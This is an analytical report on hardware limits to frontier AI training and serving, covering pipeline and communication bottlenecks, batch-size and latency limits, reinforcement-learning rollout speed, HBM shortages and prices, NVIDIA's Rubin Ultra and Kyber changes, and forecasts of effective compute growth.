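In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 480 billion parameters that processes 16 million tokens per training step, or about 2,000 texts of 8,000 tokens. A cluster of 32,768 GPUs could train this model as 64 copies, each on 512 GPUs. Each copy would be a pipeline of 16 stages, with 32 GPUs sharing the layers in each stage by tensor parallelism.

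Each copy receives 32 texts. The first stage runs the first text through its layers, passes the activations to the second stage and starts on the next text. When a text reaches the end of the pipeline, the backward pass goes through the stages in reverse order and computes the gradients. After all 32 texts, the 64 copies add up their gradients, update the weights and start the next step.

The later stages have nothing to do until the first text reaches them, and the early stages wait for the backward pass to return. In a simple schedule, the share of time that GPUs are idle is:

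(stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + texts per copy)

With 16 stages and 32 texts per copy, the idle time is 32 per cent. Doubling the number of copies without changing the number of tokens per step would leave 16 texts for each and raise the idle time to 48 per cent. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a newer schedule that removes the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass. It uses about twice the memory and needs at least 31 texts per copy in this example, so it would work for the original cluster but not for the doubled one.

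### When calculation hides communication

Chips can send data while they calculate, so communication adds no time if they have other work to do meanwhile and the transfer finishes before that work does.

GPUs can easily exchange gradients between copies while they calculate. A layer's gradients are ready as soon as the backward pass has finished with that layer, so the GPUs can send them while they work on the remaining layers. In the example, each GPU receives about 3.8 gigabytes of gradient data per step, which takes 75 milliseconds at InfiniBand's 50 GB/s. The calculations for each step would take an H100 3.7 seconds at 40 per cent of its peak speed. In a cluster with ten times as many copies and the same number of tokens per step, they would take only 0.37 seconds, while the exchange would still take 75 milliseconds.

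Communication in tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with computation because the next calculation usually needs the result of the exchange, so developers keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up system.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for when links are fast enough for expert parallelism. If a token is represented by *h* numbers and an expert's inner layer has width *d*, running the expert on that token takes 6*hd* FLOP, and sending the token to the expert and back transfers 3*h* bytes. The system therefore does 2*d* FLOP per byte sent, which is 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The links are fast enough if the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its link bandwidth is at most this number.

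An H100 can do 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which is about 4,400 for every byte that NVLink can send and 40,000 for every byte that InfiniBand can send. NVLink is therefore fast enough for the transfers to finish while the GPU computes. Over InfiniBand, the transfers would take 6.5 times as long as the arithmetic at peak speed, unless software reduced the traffic by sending a token no more than once to any server.

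DeepSeek overlaps communication with computation by dividing the experts into small groups. While the chip runs one group, it receives tokens for the next and sends results from the previous one. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as running the steps separately. The company advises chip designers not to add bandwidth beyond the point where computation hides the communication time, since it would bring little benefit. Wider experts also do more arithmetic per byte, so larger models can be easier to train over slow links. *Agora* (2026), which describes pretraining on computers that participants connect over the internet, likewise finds that communication limits training less as models grow.

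The fixed delay of each exchange can also slow training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that this happened with the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on the Alps supercomputer, because the training software made many small exchanges. The engineers combined small gradient exchanges into larger ones, one of several changes that let the system keep about 80 per cent of its efficiency when it grew from 32 to 4,096 GPUs.

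Larger scale-up systems help most in very large clusters. Arfeen and colleagues found little difference between NVLink groups of 8 and 32 GPUs when 8,000 GPUs trained the 480-billion-parameter model. At 32,000 GPUs, utilization was 68 per cent with groups of 8 and 87 per cent with groups of 32, so the larger groups trained the model about 28 per cent faster.

They also make each failure idle more GPUs. If one GPU fails in a group of 64 that shares every layer, the other 63 have to stop too. In a cluster of 32,000 GPUs, 32 failures in different groups would idle about 2,000 GPUs, or 6 per cent of the total. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs and giving each one more power. In their simulations, this reduced the loss to less than 1 per cent.

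### The limit set by batch size and delay

Training steps have to run one after another because each starts from the weights that the last one produced. Developers can use fewer steps by processing more tokens in each, but only up to a point. Each step uses a gradient estimated from a sample of text. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, more tokens hardly improve the step.

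The number of tokens at which returns start to diminish is called the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

A step at the critical batch size achieves half of the largest possible improvement. A batch with four times as many tokens achieves 80 per cent of it, so four times the arithmetic gives only 1.6 times the improvement.

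This limits how large a training run can be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 layers, each of which needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the delay between chips, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds however many GPUs share the work. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on 8.6×10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for dense models, that is enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters, which would take about 2×10³¹ FLOP to train.

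Efficiency would start to fall at a much smaller run size. The paper's simulations searched for the best way to divide a three-month training run among GPUs. The table shows the run size at which utilization falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers with 8 GPUs, linked by InfiniBand | 2×10²⁸ | 7×10²⁸ |
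| The same, with all delays ten times shorter | 1×10²⁹ | 7×10²⁸ |
| NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs | 4×10²⁹ | 7×10²⁹ |
| NVLink bandwidth and shorter delays | 5×10³¹ | 1×10³² |

A newer chip can have a lower threshold than an older one. For dense models, the threshold was 3×10²⁸ FLOP on the A100 and slightly lower on the newer H100, whose arithmetic speed had grown more than its network bandwidth.

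In 2024, the largest training runs were about a hundredth of the size at which these problems would begin, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach that size in about three years. Nesov projects that pretraining compute will reach 2×10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2×10²⁹ in 2031. The 2031 figure is above the threshold for H100 servers but below the threshold if every link had NVLink bandwidth. Racks of 72 GPUs and Google's pods of 9,600 TPUs bring hardware closer to having fast links everywhere, though links between racks are still much slower than links inside them.

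Batch sizes have changed more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens in a run of only about 10²⁵ FLOP, with up to 94.4 million tokens per step. That is 24 times the batch size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. Their limits rise with the square of the batch size, so they would be more than 500 times higher if other large models can use such batches. They also considered an optimistic case, based on an earlier DeepSeek formula, in which efficiency would not drop until 3×10³³ FLOP. For a run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size, that formula gives a batch of about 43 million tokens, less than half the maximum DeepSeek used.

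One model is limited evidence, and DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to finish sooner. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter rather than 20. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the useful batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with model size. A model trained on less data might therefore need smaller batches. Still, delay seems unlikely to limit pretraining before 2031 if developers have enough data to keep batches this large.

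### Reinforcement learning waits for the slowest attempt

Each round of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that only generation has to proceed token by token. A typical round for a 32-billion-parameter model has about 8,000 attempts, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025).

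If the update has to wait for every attempt, the longest attempt determines when the round ends, and adding chips does little to shorten it. The table shows how many rounds fit into 90 days if scoring and updating take two minutes.

| Longest attempt | 20 tokens per second | 80 tokens per second | 300 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 8,500 | 24,300 | 44,900 |
| 50,000 tokens | 3,000 | 10,400 | 27,100 |
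| 200,000 tokens | 770 | 3,000 | 9,900 |

When each attempt is 200,000 tokens long, a model that writes 15 times as fast can complete 13 times as many training rounds in the same time. When each attempt is 16,000 tokens long, it can complete only five times as many, because scoring and updating take up more of each round.

Published training runs are near the slow end of this table. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Its training rounds took a median of 889 seconds, including 770 seconds for generation. The average attempt had about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, which implies a speed of roughly 21 tokens per second for those attempts. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at 15 to 20 minutes per round for a 32-billion-parameter model, which allows at most 8,600 rounds in 90 days. It identifies HBM bandwidth as the main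 limit on generation speed.

Developers may not need thousands of rounds. The Cantonese model trained for 300 rounds in 76 hours. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also finds that early rounds contribute a disproportionate share of the improvement. Leading developers do not publish how many rounds they use, so it is hard to know how often decode speed limits their training.

### How much of the time goes to generation

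*SRT* (2026) reports that this share averaged 65 per cent across four training methods for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), it ranged from 58 to 71 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. Longer outputs increase the share. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of about 70 and 85 per cent, and of over 90 per cent when outputs were long.

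For the Cantonese models, the share of time spent on generation depended heavily on the length of the attempts. In the first stage, with short attempts, generation took 37 per cent of the time for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 23 per cent for the mixture-of-experts model. In the second stage, with longer reasoning, it took 81 and 87 per cent. All these models are much smaller than the leading closed ones, whose developers have not published comparable figures.

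A few slow attempts take up much of the generation time. In one round that *EfficientRollout* measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 99 per cent of attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. For three quarters of the round, the chips were working on at most 1 per cent of the attempts. They still had to read all the weights for every token, so higher memory bandwidth would shorten this period, but adding chips to run more attempts would not.

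Speculative decoding also shortens this stage. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that it made generation 1.54 to 1.77 times as fast without changing the model's accuracy during training. Whole rounds became only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast because the other stages took as long as before.

### Updating without waiting

Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets some chips update the model while others keep generating attempts. In the example where the model generates 50,000-token attempts at 80 tokens per second, each attempt takes 625 seconds and each update takes two minutes. With enough chips generating attempts, training could update the model every two minutes instead of every 12, or about 65,000 times in 90 days instead of 10,400.

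The drawback is that the model changes while an attempt is in progress. In this example, the model would be updated about five times during an attempt, so it would learn partly from the behaviour of older versions. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while finished attempts wait for the trainer. A common safeguard is to reject attempts that are more than a set number of updates old. The paper's own method for controlling the lag improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with accepting every attempt, and kept the time savings.

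With this method, decode speed affects how outdated the attempts are more than how often the model can update. Faster memory lets developers keep this lag small or use longer attempts with the same lag. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that some stages still have to wait for data from others and developers have to balance speed against stable learning.

DeepSeek also interrupts generation to use the chips for more urgent work. Its system saves every token, so it can resume an interrupted attempt where it stopped. Restarting from the beginning would bias the model toward shorter answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish before the next interruption.

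### Where faster memory and links do not help

If developers run short of text, they can train on the same data repeatedly, but this can require smaller batches. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed set of 1 billion tokens. The largest model did best with 64 texts per step, or about 262,000 tokens, while common recipes for models of this size use 512 to 2,048 texts. Random variation between small batches seems to stop the model from memorizing the data too closely. With enough time, training with a small batch on 16 GPUs gave a better model than using a large batch on 64 GPUs.

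Training with smaller batches takes more sequential steps. Min extrapolated the results to a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. Training would go through the data 214 times in 340 million steps, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. It would use about 9×10²⁶ FLOP, less than Nesov assumes for a single training run in 2026. In Min's simulation, dividing the model among eight times as many GPUs made training only 3.75 times as fast, and adding more GPUs did not speed it up further. Shorter delays between chips would help somewhat, but the shortage of text would remain. Min calls the example illustrative because it goes far beyond the models tested and may not apply to mixture-of-experts models.

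Reinforcement learning can also lack useful feedback. If every attempt at a task fails, the scores don't show which approach was better. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 tries on average, all 8,000 attempts in a round would fail 45 per cent of the time. Faster chips allow more attempts, but they don't make the scores more accurate. Accuracy matters most for tasks that no simple test can check. DeepSeek has the model grade its attempts at these tasks against written criteria, so mistakes in the grading can become part of what the model learns.

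Agents also spend time waiting for other software. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens at 80 tokens per second and waits ten minutes for programs and tests to run. Doubling its writing speed would cut the total time from about 20 minutes to 15, and even instant writing would leave the ten minutes of waiting. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once, which lets many agents work in parallel but doesn't make a slow test finish sooner.

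## Where supply and manufacturing hold the hardware back

The serving limits above assume that NVIDIA's systems arrive on schedule and with the memory the company announced. By late 2026, neither looked certain for the systems due in 2027, partly because memory makers could not produce enough HBM.

### Why HBM is hard to make in quantity

A fault in one die, or in the bond between two dies, can ruin a whole stack. If each layer succeeds 98 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 78 per cent of 12-layer stacks. SK hynix's yield, the share of its output that is usable, is about 70 per cent for HBM3E, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). For a 12-layer stack, that would mean each layer succeeds about 97 per cent of the time.

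HBM4 is harder to make than HBM3E. Its extra connections make each die larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. Some makers also now build the base die as a more complex logic chip. The market research firm TrendForce predicted in *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) that HBM4 would cost over 30 per cent more than its predecessor. HBM3E's initial premium was about 20 per cent.

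Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the HBM for the leading AI chips. They make ordinary DRAM on the same production lines (S&P Global, 2026), so making more HBM leaves less memory for servers, PCs and phones. The wafer and bit shares in the table are estimates from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

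| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, compared with other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5x |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9x |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9x |

For a time, makers also earned less from HBM than from ordinary DRAM. They sell HBM under annual contracts, so its price lagged when ordinary DRAM prices rose steeply from the second half of 2025. By early 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found that HBM sold for nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM, although it cost roughly three times as much to make. Makers could therefore threaten to shift production away from HBM unless buyers paid more for it in 2027.

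### Prices and output in 2027

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each AI chip component goes to NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, the bottleneck was advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. HBM became the main constraint after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. The four companies used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, but only about 11 per cent of the most advanced logic wafers over 2024 and 2025.

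HBM's share of the four companies' spending on chip components rose from about half in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Their total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. These figures cover the cost of making the chips, not the much higher prices that customers pay.

Forecasts of the 2027 price of HBM rose during 2026. In August, TrendForce (2026) reported that analysts in the Korean press expected an increase of more than 50 per cent and that the bank UBS expected about 79 per cent. In November, TrendForce itself forecast an increase of 122 per cent, from an average of $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). HBM4 alone would cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit. At those averages, the 288 gigabytes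 of HBM in a GPU like Rubin would cost about $8,500 in 2027, up from $3,800. The 1 terabyte that NVIDIA had planned for each of its next GPUs would cost about $30,000.

Buyers and suppliers had not agreed on 2027 contracts by mid-August, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), so these prices are forecasts of what they will negotiate.

Rising memory prices also limit what else cloud companies can afford. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) predicts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 50 per cent in 2027, and that the share going to memory and flash storage will rise from 47 to 68 per cent. If both predictions are right, spending on memory and storage will more than double, while spending on everything else will fall by about 9 per cent. Much of the extra money would go to higher prices rather than more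 hardware.

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027. That makes it hard for the world's total AI memory bandwidth to keep growing 4.1-fold per year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for recent years. Each gigabyte of HBM4 in a Rubin GPU supplies 2.4 times the bandwidth of a gigabyte of HBM3E in a GB300, and TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51 per cent of shipments in 2027. Even if no HBM4 had shipped in 2026, the bandwidth shipped would grow only about 2.7-fold in 2027. Shorter stacks could raise this figure, because they have more bandwidth per gigabyte.

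Epoch AI expects HBM to remain a bottleneck through 2027 and says customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that today's investment could lead to overcapacity later.

### What NVIDIA has changed

Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, is due in 2027. NVIDIA originally announced it as a package with four compute dies and 16 stacks of HBM4E totaling 1 terabyte, for the 144-package Kyber rack.

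In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance. It also reported in July that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because manufacturers were struggling to make its midplane. 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* describes this board as 78 layers thick, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards. Connecting the same 144 GPUs with copper cables instead would take more than 20,000 cables.

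NVIDIA's temporary alternative was to place two 72-GPU racks back to back and join them with copper. According to SemiAnalysis, the company dropped it after cloud companies objected to the unusual design and the work of maintaining it. SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to make up for the missing systems by selling more 72-package racks.

In its denial, NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact", but did not say whether Kyber was late (*Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). Around the same time, its chief executive promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems, also without addressing the delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The claim of a delay therefore still rests on SemiAnalysis' reporting. The Kyber Galaxy system that NVIDIA announced at its Washington conference in December is separate from the delayed rack,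 and is a 72-GPU design for data centres in orbit (杨, 2026, *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*).

The memory cuts became public in August. The Information reported that NVIDIA was testing Rubin Ultra samples with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory, some of them with HBM4 instead of HBM4E, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware. The current Rubin has 288 gigabytes. TrendForce wrote that NVIDIA had not yet chosen among four options, which combine HBM4 or HBM4E with stacks of 8 or 12 layers. It said the plans changed because memory makers will have too few wafers for HBM in 2027 and may not finish testing 12-layer HBM4E in time.

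By September, NVIDIA was reportedly moving towards 8-layer stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

The two sample sizes fit this account. If each layer stores as much as in Samsung's 12-layer stacks, an 8-layer stack holds 24 gigabytes of HBM4 or 32 gigabytes of HBM4E, and eight such stacks hold 192 or 256 gigabytes. Much of the drop from 1 terabyte therefore comes from halving the number of stacks in a package, and the rest from making them shorter.

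### The serving limit with 72-package racks

Nesov's figure of 442 trillion parameters for 2028 is based on Kyber racks full of four-die packages. The calculation below applies the same rule to the smaller racks, with a target of 80 tokens per second, a threefold gain from speculative decoding, 4-bit weights, and KV caches that fill half the memory.

With eight 8-layer stacks of HBM4 per package, a rack of 72 packages holds 13.8 terabytes. TrendForce expects an improved HBM4 to reach 11 to 12 gigabits per second per pin. At 11 gigabits per second, each package has a bandwidth of 22.5 terabytes per second and can read its whole memory in 8.5 milliseconds. A pass through seven racks takes 34 milliseconds, which is within the 37.5 allowed, but a pass through eight would take 38.4. Seven racks hold 97 terabytes, which limits the model to 97 trillion parameters.

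HBM4E increases capacity and speed. At 14 gigabits per second per pin, a package with 256 gigabytes of memory takes 8.9 milliseconds to read all of it. Seven racks again fit within the time allowed, and the limit is 129 trillion.

The table changes one part of the plan at a time. The last column uses the rearranged formula, which allows fractions of a rack.

| Rack and memory | Memory per package | Racks in the pipeline | Serving limit (trillions) | Limit without rounding |
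|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 packages, 16 stacks of 12-layer HBM4E | 768 GB | 4 | 442 | 509 |
| 144 packages, 8 stacks of 12-layer HBM4E | 384 GB | 4 | 221 | 254 |
| 72 packages, 8 stacks of 12-layer HBM4E | 384 GB | 4 | 111 | 127 |
| 72 packages, 8 stacks of 8-layer HBM4E | 256 GB | 7 | 129 | 136 |
| 72 packages, 8 stacks of 8-layer HBM4 | 192 GB | 7 | 97 | 108 |

The first row uses 768 gigabytes because sixteen 12-layer stacks hold that much, and it matches Nesov's total. With the full terabyte per package, only three racks would fit within the time, and the limit would still be 442 trillion.

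The cancelled four-die package and the delayed rack each halve the limit. Shorter stacks raise it slightly, from 111 to 129 trillion, because the racks have fewer KV caches to read, although about half of that rise comes from rounding to whole racks. Falling back to HBM4 lowers the limit by about a quarter.

The results also depend on pin speed. If HBM4 runs at 12 gigabits per second, an eighth rack fits and the limit is 111 trillion. At the current Rubin's 9.4 gigabits per second, only six racks fit and the limit falls to 83 trillion. Like Nesov's original figures, these are upper bounds.

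The change matters little for models trained in 2026 and 2027, because Nesov expects developers to want at most 30 trillion parameters at 8x sparsity. In 2028, however, they would want 240 trillion parameters, and the serving limit would replace compute as the constraint on model size.

Developers could adapt without making their models proportionally weaker. They could keep the 7.9 trillion active parameters that Nesov estimates for 2028 and reduce the sparsity from 30x to between 12x and 16x. They could also accept slower output. At 40 tokens per second, the limit would be about 221 trillion total parameters with HBM4 and 276 trillion with HBM4E, though this would require a pipeline of 15 or 16 racks. Google may not face the same choice, since its TPU 8i pods already link up to 1,152 chips.

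### What shorter stacks save and lose

An 8-layer stack has a third less capacity than a 12-layer stack but the same number of data pins. A GPU with 8-layer stacks can therefore read a model just as fast, as long as the model and its caches still fit. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA's main goal for Rubin Ultra is faster pins, so TrendForce expects any cut to be in the number of layers.

Shorter stacks also let memory makers supply more GPUs. The dies in two 12-layer stacks are enough for three 8-layer ones, so the same supply could equip 50 per cent more GPUs. Yield should improve as well, since each stack has fewer layers that can fail. In August, NVIDIA reportedly asked for more 8-layer stacks for the current Rubin generation too. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) lists the shortage, heat and packaging yield among the reasons.

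The saving in money is smaller, because each stack needs a base die however many layers it has. Memory in 8-layer stacks costs 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabyte than in 12-layer stacks, according to TrendForce estimates reported by 박 (2026) in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. An 8-layer stack therefore costs 73 to 80 per cent as much as a 12-layer one. Equipping 50 per cent more GPUs would also take 50 per cent more processors and packaging, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic wafers to become scarcer over the next few years.

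Shorter memory stacks leave operators less room for KV caches. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes. A current Rubin rack then has 15.7 terabytes left for caches, while a rack with 192 gigabytes per GPU would have 8.8, or 44 per cent less. It could serve only a little over half as many users at once, and each token would cost more. The GB300's large cost advantage over the GB200 came mainly from extra memory, so shorter stacks could undo some of that gain. Operators could spread the model over more racks, and *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) suggests that buyers may have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

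### Export controls and Chinese HBM

China was a major buyer of HBM until new US export controls effectively ended sales at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before the controls took effect. Chinese chip designers now depend on stockpiles and domestic production, mainly by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker.

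CXMT began making HBM3E in small quantities in 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October it sent samples to two Chinese AI chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, EconoTimes reports. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's output is usable, according to unnamed Reuters sources cited in ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many dies per working stack as SK hynix does at 70 per cent. Companies normally wait for better yields before starting production. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes CXMT's decision to start anyway to the shortage in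 China, where restrictions on importing equipment also limit how quickly the company can expand.

HBM3E does not by itself keep Chinese models small. Reading a full stack at top speed takes 29 milliseconds, so by Nesov's rule a model must fit on a single scale-up system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 49 terabytes of memory, and a system of that size with the fastest HBM3E could run a model of up to 49 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

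Such a system would need about 1,360 stacks, compared with 576 in a Rubin rack, and would have only about a fifth more bandwidth. Each stack would also be expensive because of CXMT's yields. The controls will therefore probably do more to limit how many copies of a large model Chinese companies can run, and to raise the cost of running them, than to limit how large a single model can be. The companies may respond with slower output, smaller KV caches or less use of long texts.

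The shortage also complicates Nesov's explanation for the high sparsity of Chinese models. Sparsity reduces the arithmetic a model needs, but experts still take up memory when they are not in use, and Chinese companies are short of both computing power and memory. If HBM becomes the tighter constraint, Chinese developers would have reason to make their models less sparse.

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, companies in other countries can run it on NVIDIA's newest hardware, so the controls do not raise costs for all of the model's users. A shortage in China is therefore weak evidence of how soon downloadable models with strong cyber ability will appear elsewhere.

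### From launch to volume use

New hardware takes months to affect the models people use. NVIDIA has to produce enough racks, operators have to install them, and developers then have to train and adapt models to use the extra memory.

In December 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks per month, with 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM4 (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Even at this rate, a full year of shipments would add about 17 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for the world's existing AI chips. Older systems will therefore continue to do much of the world's AI computing in 2027.

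Installation takes longer than delivery. NVIDIA says setting up an AI data centre takes about six months. The company and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to sell containers with seven racks already assembled, which could reduce this to 14 days, not including the time needed to prepare the site.

A developer can try a larger model before the hardware reaches volume production. Four Rubin racks are enough for one copy of a model at the serving limit, so a company could test it within weeks of the first deliveries. Serving it to millions of people takes thousands of racks, and reinforcement learning also needs many copies running at once. Nesov assumes about a year between a system's release and its wide use, which is reasonable for a public service but too long for a company's first internal tests.

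By the same assumption, a Kyber rack that arrives in 2028 would not be widely used until 2029. With two-die packages and 8-layer HBM4E, it could run a model of about 258 trillion parameters, a little over half the number Nesov originally calculated for 2028.

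## What the hardware trends imply for capability growth

Forecasters usually convert hardware into effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing, because the ability to run a larger model does not determine how much better that model will be. A developer that doubles its FLOP, or finds a method that needs half as many, doubles its effective compute. Forecasters then look for two existing models whose effective compute differs by a similar ratio and assume that the next gain in capability will be about as large as the gain between those two.

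Nesov made such an estimate for the largest models of 2026, 2028 and 2031. It is informal, and several of its steps are guesses.

### From chips to effective compute

Nesov expects the largest model to have 24 times as many total parameters in 2028 as in 2026. If active parameters and training data grew in the same proportion, training would take 24², or 576, times as much compute. Nesov expects only about 15 times as much, from 1.3×10²⁷ to 2×10²⁸ FLOP, because much of the growth in parameters comes from higher sparsity and because training data is scarce.

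Most of the 15-fold increase comes from building more computing capacity rather than from better chips. Nesov assumes that the 2026 model trained on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, which draw about 300 megawatts, and that the 2028 model will train on 3 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. The 2028 model would therefore use ten times the power, with about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt.

The forecast's weak point is how much power one training run will get. Nesov expects a leading company to have 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI plans to have a similar amount, "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. But no company has said it will use 3 of its 10 gigawatts for a single pretraining run.

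Sparsity also raises effective compute. In the 2025 study that Nesov relies on, a model with 8x sparsity needs about a third as much training compute as an equally good dense model, and one with 30x sparsity needs about a sixth. Moving from 8x to 30x sparsity therefore doubles effective compute, bringing the total to 30 times the 2026 level.

Memory affects the calculation mainly here, because sparse models must keep their inactive experts in memory. With the smaller racks now reported for 2027, the 2028 model might reach only 12x to 16x sparsity. Interpolating between the study's two figures gives a gain of about 1.2- to 1.4-fold instead of twofold. The final estimate would then fall from 20 times the 2026 level to between 12 and 14 times. Forecasters use a logarithmic scale because each doubling of compute tends to bring a similar gain, and on that scale the loss is 12 to 17 per cent.

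Finally, Nesov lowers the total from 30 to 20, which is a guess at the effect of the data shortage. The study's figures assume plenty of fresh data, but the 2028 model would have less than a quarter of what it needs. One critic argued that the best ratio of data to parameters rises with compute, which would make the shortage worse. The critic also pointed out that companies may have far more data than outsiders think, including images, video and code from their users.

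### The 2028 and 2031 comparisons

To estimate how much a 20-fold increase in training compute improves a model, Nesov looks for one trained with a twentieth of the 2026 level, or about 6×10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, probably used three times that much, but it was probably smaller than the best size for its training compute. Nesov guesses that these two differences cancel out. Nesov also guesses that OpenAI built o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.1 was about as strong as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Nesov compares these models with Mythos 5, Anthropic's largest model of mid-2026, which Nesov thinks used about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP.

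Nesov concludes that the 2028 model might surpass Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Sonnet 4.5. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, give a rough idea of that gap. METR estimates how long a software task can take a person before a model's success rate on it drops below 80 per cent. The figure was 38 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 186 minutes for Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, in April 2026.

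Reinforcement learning makes this comparison shaky. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. If GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 share a pretrained model, the same 20-fold ratio separates Mythos 5 from both, but the gap in ability between Mythos 5 and GPT-4o is much larger. Nesov's choice of GPT-5.1 removes some of the effect of reinforcement learning, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much more reinforcement learning Mythos 5 received.

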